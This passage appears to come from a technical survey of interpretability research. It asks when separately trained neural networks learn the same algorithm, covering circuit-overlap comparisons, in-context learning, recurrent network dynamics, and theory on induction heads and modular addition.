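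Circuits for different tasks seem to overlap mainly because MLP blocks do general work. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The choice of extraction method also affected the overlap. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, which is lower than the 0.56 overlap between the circuits one of those methods found for two different tasks.

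Shared components are weak evidence of a shared algorithm. For example, Merullo and colleagues found that two tasks in GPT-2 medium use overlapping components, but the overlap could come from general-purpose heads. Their experiment adjusting four of the heads is therefore better evidence.

### How ties and baselines change the answer

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows that an apparently minor choice can reverse a conclusion. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. One comparison was between an ordinary network and one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero.

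*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each network and found an average overlap of 0.67. But many heads had the same score, and the program broke ties by choosing heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both networks. With ties broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. The paper's July abstract described the set of selected heads as stable, but the revised version withdraws this claim.

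Groups of connections overlapped by 0.16, about the same as a random baseline that took their scores into account. Two extractions from the sparse network overlapped by about 0.8, but random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77, so even a high overlap can be uninformative.

The result shows that the first figure was not evidence of similarity, but it does not show that the two networks use different algorithms. Head numbers are arbitrary, so two networks with the same algorithm could have almost none in common.

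The size of a circuit depends on similar choices. Sheng and Fu compared networks that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints, and found that the ranking of their circuits by size changed with how much extra loss the method allowed. The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the unit of comparison. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (*Judge Circuits*, 2026) reports that circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B overlap much more in their components than in their connections.

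### Families of prompts within one task

Some variation within a model is real rather than noise. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in indirect-object identification. Their method starts from the attention heads that affect the answer and works backwards, identifying the signals that made each head attend where it did. The prompts varied in wording, with 15 versions, and in whether the correct name came first or second.

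In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they fell into a larger number of small groups by wording. Averaging over prompts would hide this difference, and it could create a false one if researchers tested two models on different mixtures of prompts.

The same head can also use different information to perform the same function. When the right name comes second, as in the John-and-Mary sentence, one of GPT-2 small's name movers finds "Mary" through a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as marking the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, the head uses more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' test of whether a description fits. But the signals themselves differed markedly between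 the two name orders.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one group of prompts works on another, which Franco and colleagues didn't do, and found uneven transfer. In one experiment, a circuit found on prompts with the right name first scored 0.87 on those prompts and 0.54 on prompts with the other order. A circuit found on the other order scored at least 0.93 on both. Some circuits therefore cover only part of what the model does on a task, even when they look complete on the prompts used to find them.

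### Different attention patterns in bracket matching

Conversely, networks that look different can share an important property. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method adds each opening bracket to the top of a stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that focused on the last unmatched opening bracket, as if reading the top of the stack.

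Wen and colleagues found that networks with at least 97% accuracy typically didn't have this pattern, and that their patterns varied widely. They also worked out why so many patterns are possible. They assumed that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth of nesting. For such a network to predict perfectly on strings of any length, its second layer must satisfy

$$\big(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}}\big)^{\top}W_K^{\top}W_Q\,\big(e_1-e_2\big)=0,$$

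where *e*_open and *e*_close are the first layer's vectors for a matching pair, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are its vectors for any two closing brackets. The equation means that the two members of a pair receive attention in the same ratio, whichever closing bracket the network is predicting from. The vectors that the network copies from them can then cancel. After "[()", for example, the round brackets cancel and the square one remains, so the next closing bracket has to be "]".

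The proof adds matched pairs to a string. However many it adds, the prediction must not change, so the pairs' contributions have to cancel. Many attention patterns allow this, including equal attention to every position. Networks with very different attention patterns can therefore all work by cancelling matched pairs, and a researcher who compared only the patterns would miss this similarity.

Wen and colleagues also prove that pruning a large enough random transformer can produce an approximation of any smaller transformer. A search with enough freedom to choose connections could therefore produce a working circuit that the intact model doesn't use, which is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' two circuits.

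### What a sound comparison needs

These findings suggest four requirements for comparing circuits between models:

1. **Repeated extraction.** Researchers should extract several circuits from each model, keep different types of prompt separate, and check whether circuits from different models differ more than repeats from the same model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. This is expensive, since their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.
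2. **Matched random controls.** The random sets should have the same number and type of components, from the same layers, and ties should be broken at random.
3. **A test of function.** Within one model, researchers can run a circuit from one condition on another, as *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) does across tasks. Between models, a connection usually has no exact counterpart. Researchers can instead test both models for the same intermediate value, in a layer before the answer appears, or transplant a block from one to the other, as Zeng and colleagues did with recurrent layers.
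4. **Several types of ablation.** In the copying task, each band's connections had a small advantage on their own band, which was significant when the researchers substituted values from corrupted prompts but not when they used zeros or averages. Zeros and some of the averages also lowered accuracy so much that a small advantage would have been hard to detect. The test should keep only the selected connections.

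Xu's comparison of indirect-object identification in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE meets only part of this list. Xu ran repeated random controls for two of the four groups of heads, but replaced outputs only with averages and averaged over both name orders. The results show that Pythia and OLMo depend heavily on the selected S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on the selected name movers, at least under this ablation. They don't establish that the models have different circuits, because redundancy could produce the same pattern.

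Tigges and colleagues' conclusion that Pythia models of different sizes share an algorithm is better supported, because path patching confirmed that the main types of head contribute as expected. Bayat Makou and colleagues object that the study analyzed whole heads and didn't test whether the changes it found in circuits affected how the circuits functioned. The evidence therefore supports a shared algorithm only at a coarse level, since the signals passing between heads could still differ. The study's finding that larger models use more components is less certain, because circuit size depends on the extraction threshold.

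## Training experiments on what decides the algorithm

Pretrained language models differ in data, size, architecture and training all at once, so comparing them can't show which difference led to a different circuit. Researchers can isolate the cause by training many small networks and changing one condition at a time. Many of these experiments test whether a transformer works out its answer from the context or uses the context to recall something stored in its weights. Others use recurrent networks, which neuroscientists train as models of the brain.

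### Bursty, rare and changing items

A transformer that has to label an item can copy the label from an example earlier in its context (in-context learning) or use an association stored in its weights (in-weights learning). *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) finds that the training data affects which of these develops. In-context learning emerges when the data contains many rare classes and is bursty, meaning that items appear in clusters instead of evenly over time. It emerges more strongly when an item's meaning changes from one context to the next. Burstiness plausibly makes the context more useful, because an item has probably just appeared with its label. Rare classes and changing meanings plausibly make memorizing less useful, because the network has few chances to memorize a rare item and a memorized label can be wrong in a new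 context.

Both kinds of learning could exist in one model when the data followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, as in natural language. A language model may therefore answer from its weights on some inputs and from the context on others, so the result of comparing two models can depend on which inputs the researchers pick.

The same data didn't produce in-context learning in the recurrent models of 2022. Not all recurrent designs have this limitation, since Mamba and DeltaNet later learned to look up values in their context when researchers trained them directly on recall.

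*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) varied a narrower property of the data, whether certain trigger characters were the same in every sequence. The sequences followed the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text, except that each trigger was always followed by the same character within a sequence, and that character could change between sequences. For example, "b" might always follow "a" in one sequence but not in another. Two-layer transformers learned induction whether the triggers were fixed or chosen at random for each sequence. When a trigger reappeared in a sequence, they predicted the next character correctly over 99% of the time with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones, compared with about 55% for one-layer networks.

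However, the induction heads didn't respond to the same characters. With fixed triggers, the head was active only on those triggers, which suggests that the attention layer had memorized them. With random triggers, it was active on every repeated character, so the network then had to select between the retrieved character and the usual letter-pair statistics. It often used the retrieved character when the statistics made that character unlikely. Both networks match and copy, but the fixed-trigger network selects the relevant characters before the lookup, while the random-trigger network determines afterwards whether to use the result. A test on repeated random tokens might therefore miss the induction head in the fixed-trigger network.

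### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of such chains and found that four algorithms could account for the networks' predictions.

A chain with two states, A and B, is enough to show how they differ. Suppose training included two such chains equally often. The "sticky" chain repeats its current state 90% of the time, and the "alternating" chain switches 90% of the time. The network reads A B A B A A B A and has to predict the next state.

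| Algorithm | What it does | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Compares the share of As and Bs with the training chains. Both chains produce As and Bs equally often, so it averages their predictions, 0.9 and 0.1. | 0.50 |
| Bigram retrieval | Compares the transitions with the training chains. Six of the seven are switches, which makes the alternating chain 59,049 times as likely as the sticky one. | 0.10 |
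| Unigram inference | Ignores the training chains and uses the share of As, which is five out of eight. | 0.63 |
| Bigram inference | Ignores the training chains and counts what followed A. This was A once and B three times. Adding one to each count gives 2/6. | 0.33 |

If the sequence came from the alternating chain, bigram retrieval gives exactly the right probability after only eight states. But if it came from a new chain that repeats its state 30% of the time, bigram retrieval will keep predicting about 0.10 however long the sequence gets, while bigram inference will approach 0.30. Retrieval is therefore better than inference on familiar chains but worse on new ones.

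Unlike Clock and Pizza, which return the same sums, these algorithms compute different functions, so a researcher can distinguish them by their outputs on inputs where they disagree. In one test, Park and colleagues shuffled the context. Shuffling preserves how often each state appears but destroys the transitions, so it should affect only the bigram algorithms. In the second test, they gave the network a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random chains, as they should be if the network uses retrieval.

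They trained their main networks on ten-state chains at ten levels of diversity, from 4 to 2,048 chains. The networks used retrieval when trained on few chains and inference when trained on many. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly at around 64 training chains. The switch from unigram to bigram algorithms depended more on training time. It came after roughly 600 steps, when induction heads formed, and the number of chains had almost no effect on their formation.

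When the chains had only two states, bigram inference almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains, probably because two-state chains are easy to memorize. When each token also encoded the latest transition, unigram retrieval disappeared, since the network no longer needed to build an attention circuit to count transitions. This is direct evidence that tokenization can change which algorithm a network learns. Comparisons of language model families on arithmetic can only suggest such an effect.

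Park and colleagues also modelled each network's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions, and the fit was nearly perfect. Weights fitted on familiar chains predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall during training. A good fit to the outputs doesn't show that the networks contain four separate circuits, but preliminary evidence from inside the networks supports part of the account. The researchers could reconstruct the training chains from MLP neurons when a network used bigram retrieval, but not when it used bigram inference.

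### Algorithms that appear and later give way

At intermediate diversity, the algorithm kept changing after the network had learned to predict well. With 64 chains, bigram inference replaced unigram inference, and after about 1,000 steps bigram retrieval slowly replaced bigram inference. The error on familiar chains declined smoothly throughout, so the last change was not visible in the training loss. But the error on new chains fell and then rose. Because of this effect, which researchers call transience, two checkpoints from one training run can use different algorithms.

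Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict when such changes happen. They reduce the choice to two predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes the current task is one of those seen in training, and the generalizing predictor assumes it is a new draw from the distribution that produced the training tasks. This generalizes the distinction between retrieval and inference. They test this approach on estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, on linear regression, and on classification.

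Their account treats training as a process that weighs evidence for the two predictors. It makes two assumptions:

1. Evidence for the predictor with the lower training loss accumulates, but at a decreasing rate, because loss falls as a power law during training.
2. Training starts with a preference for simple predictors. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing a predictor's code and data and taking the smallest file size. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

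After *N* training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)\;-\;\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big),$$

where *L* is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks and *K* its complexity, with *M* for memorizing and *G* for generalizing. The network's prediction is then an average of the two, in which the memorizing predictor has the weight 1/(1 + *e*^(−η)). Early in training *N* is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The first term grows with *N* and eventually outweighs the second, because memorizing gives a lower loss on the training tasks.

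Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training time before the switch. More tasks also bring the two predictors' losses closer together, which delays the switch further. With enough tasks, the switch may come so late that the network generalizes throughout training.

The equation has three free parameters (α, β and γ), which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted for each setting using checkpoints from 11 training runs. They checked it on 72 maps of behaviour, each covering a range of diversity and training time, with different network widths, context lengths and task dimensions. The predictions explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs for linear regression, agreed with 92% of the outputs for classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs for the urns. The time to the switch also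 grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as the equation predicts, although the last two observed switches came later than expected.

These are strong results for three parameters, but they cover only training tasks and settings with two main candidates. The equation also doesn't describe the very start of training, when neither predictor fits well. Because the researchers compared outputs, not weights, two networks that match the memorizing predictor could still implement it differently.

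*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines the network's internals to explain why in-context learning appears during training and then fades. It finds that in-context learning competes with a slower strategy based on in-weights learning, which eventually replaces it. But the two also cooperate by sharing parts of the network, which helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. The paper tests this account by changing the data so that the item in the question exactly matches one of the examples in the context. With this change, the long-run preference for the slower strategy disappeared and in-context learning persisted.

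This fits the equation above, in which the switch never happens if memorizing has no advantage in loss. The shared parts are another reason finding the same heads in two models is weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

### Width

Wider transformers memorized more. When Park and colleagues quadrupled the embedding width, bigram inference appeared only with 1,024 or more chains, 16 times the previous threshold. A wider network can still use bigram inference, so they attribute the change to how quickly it learns the retrieval algorithms. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same tendency when they widened the MLP layers. In their equation, it appears as a smaller penalty for complexity, with β falling exponentially as width increases.

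A small network and a large one trained on the same data can learn different algorithms because the large one has more capacity to memorize. In Zhong and colleagues' sweep of modular addition networks, width also shifted the boundary between Clock and Pizza, though whether those two count as different algorithms depends on the level of description.

### Architecture in recurrent networks

The largest training experiments involve recurrent networks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks on three tasks, using every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights). They trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 random seeds, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

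In the simplest task, three channels occasionally receive a +1 or a −1, and the network must keep reporting the last value on each, so it has to remember one of eight combinations. The researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that the network's update leaves unchanged when no input arrives. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, near the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and activity moves from these towards one corner or another.

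To compare networks, the researchers started each one near each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where its state went, which gave a graph of the fixed points and the transitions between them. The graphs were very similar across all the architectures. But the geometry of the activations, measured by how well a linear map could align two networks' activations, differed systematically by architecture and activation function.

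The other two tasks gave broadly similar results. Nearly every kind of network produced a sine wave of a given frequency by oscillating around a fixed point, with one fixed point for each frequency. The researchers left out one combination of architecture and activation function that didn't train well. All the networks added up a noisy signal by holding the running total along a line of approximate fixed points. The plain recurrent networks used a single direction, while the gated networks spread the total over several. The arrangement of fixed points in this task also varied somewhat with the activation function.

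Architecture therefore seems to change mostly the details, with two qualifications. The researchers could compare only graphs with the same number of fixed points, so in the memory task they discarded the networks with an unusual number. These were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were also the most likely to have a different algorithm. The geometric measure sometimes rated a trained network as more similar to an untrained one than to a trained network with a different activation function, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that two algorithms differ.

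### Seed

Changing only the random seed can lead to a different algorithm. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which recurrent networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions. Their outputs were the same during training, but their dynamics fell into a handful of classes. A network's activity on trained inputs only partly predicted its class. This qualifies the 2019 result, because networks can share one arrangement of fixed points on some tasks and have several different arrangements on others.

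Some parts of a solution may also vary less than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to switch between rhythms of different speeds. Several internal structures could do this, but the neurons producing the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent in most runs. The paper also cites a working-memory task in which networks encoded what they remembered in either the timing or the strength of their activity, depending on the initial weights and training settings.

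In group composition, by contrast, the seed changes which representations a network uses, while most networks still seem to follow the same steps.

### What makes solutions more alike

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much solutions vary across random seeds and what affects that variation. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds per condition, on four tasks: remembering the last value on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from movements. They trained all networks on a given task to the same loss threshold, so that differences in performance wouldn't explain the results.

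They measured the spread at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and recorded how much the error varied between networks. For weights, they calculated the distance between weight matrices after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible. For dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a linear rule that predicts the next step from the current one. If *A_x* and *A_y* are the rules for two networks, their distance is

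$$d=\min_{C}\big\lVert A_x-C A_y C^{-1}\big\rVert,$$

where *C* can be any rotation or reflection. Two networks thus count as identical if their activity evolves in the same way, whichever neurons carry it.

| What the researchers increased | Spread of dynamics | Spread of weights | Spread of behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
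| Network size | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Regularization | Falls | Falls | Falls |

When the task was harder, the networks' activity evolved in more similar ways, whether the researchers had added channels, lengthened the delay or asked for a second output. A harder task rules out more of the possible dynamics, so the remaining solutions are more alike, but the weights that produced them became less similar.

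The researchers attribute the differences in weights partly to feature learning, which is how much training changes a network's internal features from their random starting state. Harder tasks required more feature learning, so the weights moved further from their different starting points. When the researchers increased feature learning directly, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike. Behaviour on longer trials became less consistent across networks, possibly because they overfitted the training trials, so similar dynamics on familiar inputs don't guarantee similar behaviour on new ones.

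The result for size holds only when feature learning is kept constant. Widening a recurrent network in the usual way reduces feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike. Larger language models therefore may not agree more unless their training also controls for feature learning. To test regularization, the researchers penalized either the number of independent directions in the weights or the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Both penalties reduced the spread at every level.

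Huang and colleagues measured how much solutions differ from each other, which doesn't show which algorithm the networks learned. An average distance can't distinguish 50 slightly different versions of one algorithm from two tight groups with different algorithms. Changing a condition can also make networks more alike while moving all of them to a new algorithm, so Huang and colleagues' result on network size doesn't conflict with the finding that wider transformers memorize more.

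Agreement between networks may also reflect the training method more than the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalized each for activity that a linear map could predict from the activity of earlier networks. The later networks still solved the tasks, but without the fixed points that ordinary networks use as memory. They kept the information in patterns of activity that changed over time, and some did better than ordinary networks on difficult new conditions. So thousands of networks may share an arrangement of fixed points because ordinary training finds that solution more easily, not because the task requires it.

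### Changes of algorithm and changes of detail

If a change in the steps or in the information used counts as a change of algorithm, and anything else as a detail, the evidence divides as follows:

| Condition | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Number of training tasks | Algorithm: recalling known tasks or inferring a new one |
| Training time | Algorithm, often without a visible change in training loss |
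| Width of a transformer | Algorithm, when more width makes memorizing easier |
| Fixed or random triggers | Finer steps: whether the network selects before or after the lookup |
| Removing Mamba's convolutions | Finer steps: how the network joins a key to its value |
| Architecture of a recurrent network | Mostly details: geometry and number of directions |
| Seed | Usually details, but the algorithm on some tasks |
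| Penalty for resembling earlier networks | Algorithm: memory without fixed points |

The clearest changes of algorithm occur when two methods score about equally well on the training data but differ on other inputs. Small changes in data diversity, training time or network width can then determine which method the network uses. There are probably many such cases in language models, because they can answer a common question either from memory or from the prompt.

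The same experiments are harder to run on language models because each run costs far more. Trott found that Pythia seeds differed mainly in the position of their previous-token heads, which is a detail, but the seeds could also differ in what those heads contribute. Olsson and colleagues' small models still formed induction heads when trained only on books. However, checking whether induction heads form is a coarse test of the effect of data, because Bietti and colleagues' networks formed them with both fixed and random triggers but differed in when they used them.

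## Theory of which algorithms networks can represent and training prefers

Training experiments show which conditions change the algorithm a network learns, but they don't explain why separately trained networks so often learn the same one. The architecture may be able to run only a few of the algorithms for a task, or it may be able to run many, with training favouring one. Changing the training data or optimizer could lead to a different algorithm in the second case, but should not in the first. Theorists have studied both explanations for induction and modular addition, using networks much simpler than language models.

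### Why induction takes two layers

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit on what one-layer transformers can represent. To perform induction on every text of *n* tokens, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows at least in proportion to *n*, where size is the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension, and precision that grows with the logarithm of *n*.

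The proof uses a puzzle about two people. Alice has *k* bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, and only she can send a message, so she has to send at least *k* bits. Sanford and colleagues turn this into an induction problem. Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and Bob wants the third. Bob puts a question mark before that bit, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end:

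0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

Alice's bits are in bold. At the final question mark, induction outputs the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the tokens. Each token's contribution depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore add up her own tokens' contributions without knowing Bob's tokens, and send him the totals in roughly *hmp* bits. Bob adds his tokens' contributions and completes the network's computation. If the network always gives the right answer, this message lets Bob solve the puzzle, so *hmp* can't be much smaller than *k*, which is about half of *n*.

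The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can copy each of Bob's tokens to the position after it, as a previous-token head does. The vectors at Alice's positions then depend on Bob's tokens, so she can't compute their sum alone. Mamba's short convolution also moves this information before the lookup, so a single Mamba layer can be enough.

The theorem holds for almost any functions that compute queries, keys, values and outputs. It shows how size must grow with the length of the text, but doesn't establish how large real models must be. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a size of 147,456, so the bound doesn't rule out that such a layer could perform induction over 1,024 tokens. When one-layer models of ordinary width fail at induction on short texts, difficulty in training may be as much a cause as lack of capacity.

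*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs can perform basic induction. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result, still with two layers, to Markov chains of any order, in which the next token can depend on several preceding ones. But proving that a network can run one algorithm doesn't rule out others. Pointer arithmetic, which finds the token to copy in a different way, also fits into two layers. Similarly, the limit on what a recurrent state can hold rules out perfect recall of long lists but doesn't determine how a model stores short ones.

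### Margin maximization and Fourier features

Networks can represent some algorithms for modular addition that trained networks don't seem to use. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed weights for a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. The network gets every sum right even though individual neurons mix many frequencies. In trained networks, each neuron instead has a single frequency, which they explain by margin maximization.

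The margin on one sum is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one. The margin of the network is the smallest of these over the whole dataset:

$$\text{margin}(\theta)=\min_{a,b}\Big[f_{a+b}(a,b)-\max_{c\neq a+b}f_c(a,b)\Big].$$

Multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than 1 increases the margin of any network that gets every sum right, so a fair comparison requires scaling the weights to the same total size. Training with a penalty on large weights favours networks with a large margin for their size. In these networks, the output grows with the cube of the weights. If two networks of size 1 have margins of 0.1 and 0.2, reaching a margin of 10 requires multiplying the first network's weights by 4.6 but the second's by only 3.7. The second therefore reaches the same margin with a smaller penalty. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2019) shows that as the penalty's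 strength approaches zero, the margin of the best solution, scaled for size, approaches the largest possible value.

A neuron adds (*u_a* + *v_b*)²*w_c* to the score of answer *c*, where *u*, *v* and *w* are its weights for the two inputs and the output. Only the cross term 2*u_a v_b w_c* depends on both numbers. Averaged over all sums, the amount by which the neuron raises the right answer above the wrong ones is proportional to

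$$\sum_{j\neq 0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

where the hats mark the strength and phase of each frequency *j* in the weights. Suppose a neuron divides its weights evenly between two frequencies while keeping their total size. Each strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product of three falls by a factor of 2.8, and the two products together come to only 71% of the original. A neuron therefore does best with one frequency.

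The network as a whole does best when it uses every frequency, because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. With *p* = 7 there are three frequencies. The table covers the case where the wave heights add up to 3 and are split equally among the frequencies in use.

| Frequencies used | Right answer | Highest wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.87 | 1.13 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
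| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

With all three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same score, so none scores close to the right one. Morwani and colleagues prove that, with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, every network with the largest possible margin uses every frequency, and each of its neurons uses only one.

The proof assumes that training covers all possible sums and reaches the best solution, though gradient descent may not reach it. It also assumes an unusual penalty, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes, so that spreading the computation over more neurons doesn't increase the penalty. In experiments under these conditions, gradient descent came close to the predicted margin. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty, each neuron mostly used a single frequency, which typically accounted for about 90% of its power.

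### Why transformers use so few frequencies

The theorem predicts 56 frequencies for *p* = 113, but Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used five. The transformer had 512 neurons, more than the 448 the theorem requires, so width doesn't explain the gap. But it also differed from the theorem's setting in having attention, ReLU neurons and a trainable embedding, and in training on only 30% of the sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that in MLPs, a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer is enough to reduce the number of frequencies sharply. The paper's logarithmic bound shows that a few frequencies can give a reasonable margin, but it doesn't explain why training stops at a few.

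One possible reason is the weight penalty, though this is a conjecture. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, both the output and the ordinary penalty grow with the square of the weights, so spreading the work over more frequencies doesn't increase the penalty. With a trainable embedding or another layer, the output grows with the cube of the weights, while the penalty still grows with the square. If eight frequencies then share the work of one, each needs weights half as large and adds a quarter of the original penalty, so the total penalty doubles. If this is right, the solution with the largest margin in a transformer might itself have few frequencies.

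Group composition shows a similar gap. For some groups, including the groups of all reorderings of up to five objects, Morwani and colleagues prove that a network with the largest margin uses every representation except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element. If training always reached that solution, networks with different seeds would use the same representations, as strong universality requires. Chughtai and colleagues' networks used only some of them, which varied with the seed. However, the theorem needs at least 1,190 neurons for five objects, so it does not cover their main network, which had 128.

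### How initial weights select a frequency

Margin maximization describes where training should end, while He and colleagues describe how it gets there. They also analyze neurons that square their inputs. Before training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. For each frequency, let α be its strength in the input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and *D* the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. In trained networks *D* is zero, because the output wave peaks at twice the angle the neuron prefers. While the weights are small, these quantities change at the rates

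$$\dot\alpha\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D\approx -p\Big(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D.$$

In these equations, frequencies don't affect one another, and neither do neurons. A frequency grows fastest when *D* is near zero, and its growth speeds up as it gets stronger. Suppose two perfectly aligned frequencies start with output strengths of 0.0011 and 0.0010, and input strengths √2 times as large. By the time the first reaches 0.11, the second has reached only 0.01, so the first has gone from 1.1 times as strong as the second to 11 times. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove that if every frequency starts at the same strength, the one with the best initial alignment comes to dominate the neuron. In their experiments, a larger initial strength also helped a frequency dominate.

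They also show that, while the weights are small, reducing the usual training loss is equivalent to increasing the average amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the mean score. Early training therefore increases a kind of margin even without a weight penalty. This average doesn't reward a network for covering every frequency, but a wide network will probably cover them all by chance. Their network had about 47 neurons per frequency.

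The mechanism can therefore explain why a neuron has its particular frequency, but not why transformers use so few frequencies. It leaves out the trainable embedding that all of a transformer's neurons share, through which they could influence one another. Two other theories from 2025 are broader. According to He and colleagues, Wang and Wang study the limit of infinitely many neurons, and Kunin and colleagues describe a trade-off between a utility that dormant neurons maximize and a cost that active neurons minimize.

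Using squares instead of ReLU seems to be a fairly safe simplification. When He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with squaring, the network still got every sum right. Replacing ReLU with cubing reduced accuracy to 4%. Training on all the sums departs further from practice. In a run that held out a quarter of them, several frequencies kept growing in each neuron while the network memorized the training set, and weight decay later removed the weaker ones.

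### When training finds a shortcut instead of induction

Training data can determine which algorithm a network learns, whereas initial weights determine which version of a given algorithm it learns. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) give a transformer sequences such as "x x x T O x x x T", where the x's are arbitrary tokens and the transformer must output O, the token that followed the first trigger T. In training, the two stretches of x's always have the same length, so the network can succeed in two ways. It can look for the earlier T, as an induction head does, or it can learn to infer the answer's position from the sequence length, such as position 5 in a sequence of nine tokens. The positional rule fails when the two stretches differ in length.

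Wurgaft and colleagues' equation, which weighs training loss against complexity, would leave this choice to complexity, because both methods fit the training data perfectly. Kawata and colleagues find that the choice depends on which signal gradient descent strengthens more. Each length teaches a separate positional rule, such as 9 to 5 or 11 to 6, but every length strengthens the same rule for matching triggers. If *q_ℓ* is the share of sequences with stretches of length *ℓ*, the relative strength of the best positional rule is

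$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

If the length is always 3, *R* is 1. If it varies evenly from 3 to 8, *R* falls to 0.27. The network provably learns induction when *R* is below one threshold, and provably fails on some unequal stretches when *R* is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers, because adding triggers splits the matching signal but doesn't weaken the positional signal. In an example with two triggers, the positional rule dominated when the length was always 3, and the matching rule dominated when it varied from 3 to 8.

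The theorem covers a one-layer transformer that takes one large gradient step on its value matrix and then one on its attention matrix. Each token's vector already includes the previous token, so the network starts with the first half of the induction circuit. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer normally, without this help. More varied lengths again improved its accuracy on unequal stretches, though the transition was less sharp. Both networks used absolute positions, and the researchers leave open which shortcuts relative positions would allow.

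The distance between repeated words varies widely in ordinary text. If the result carries over, this variation would help explain why so many language models learn induction heads.

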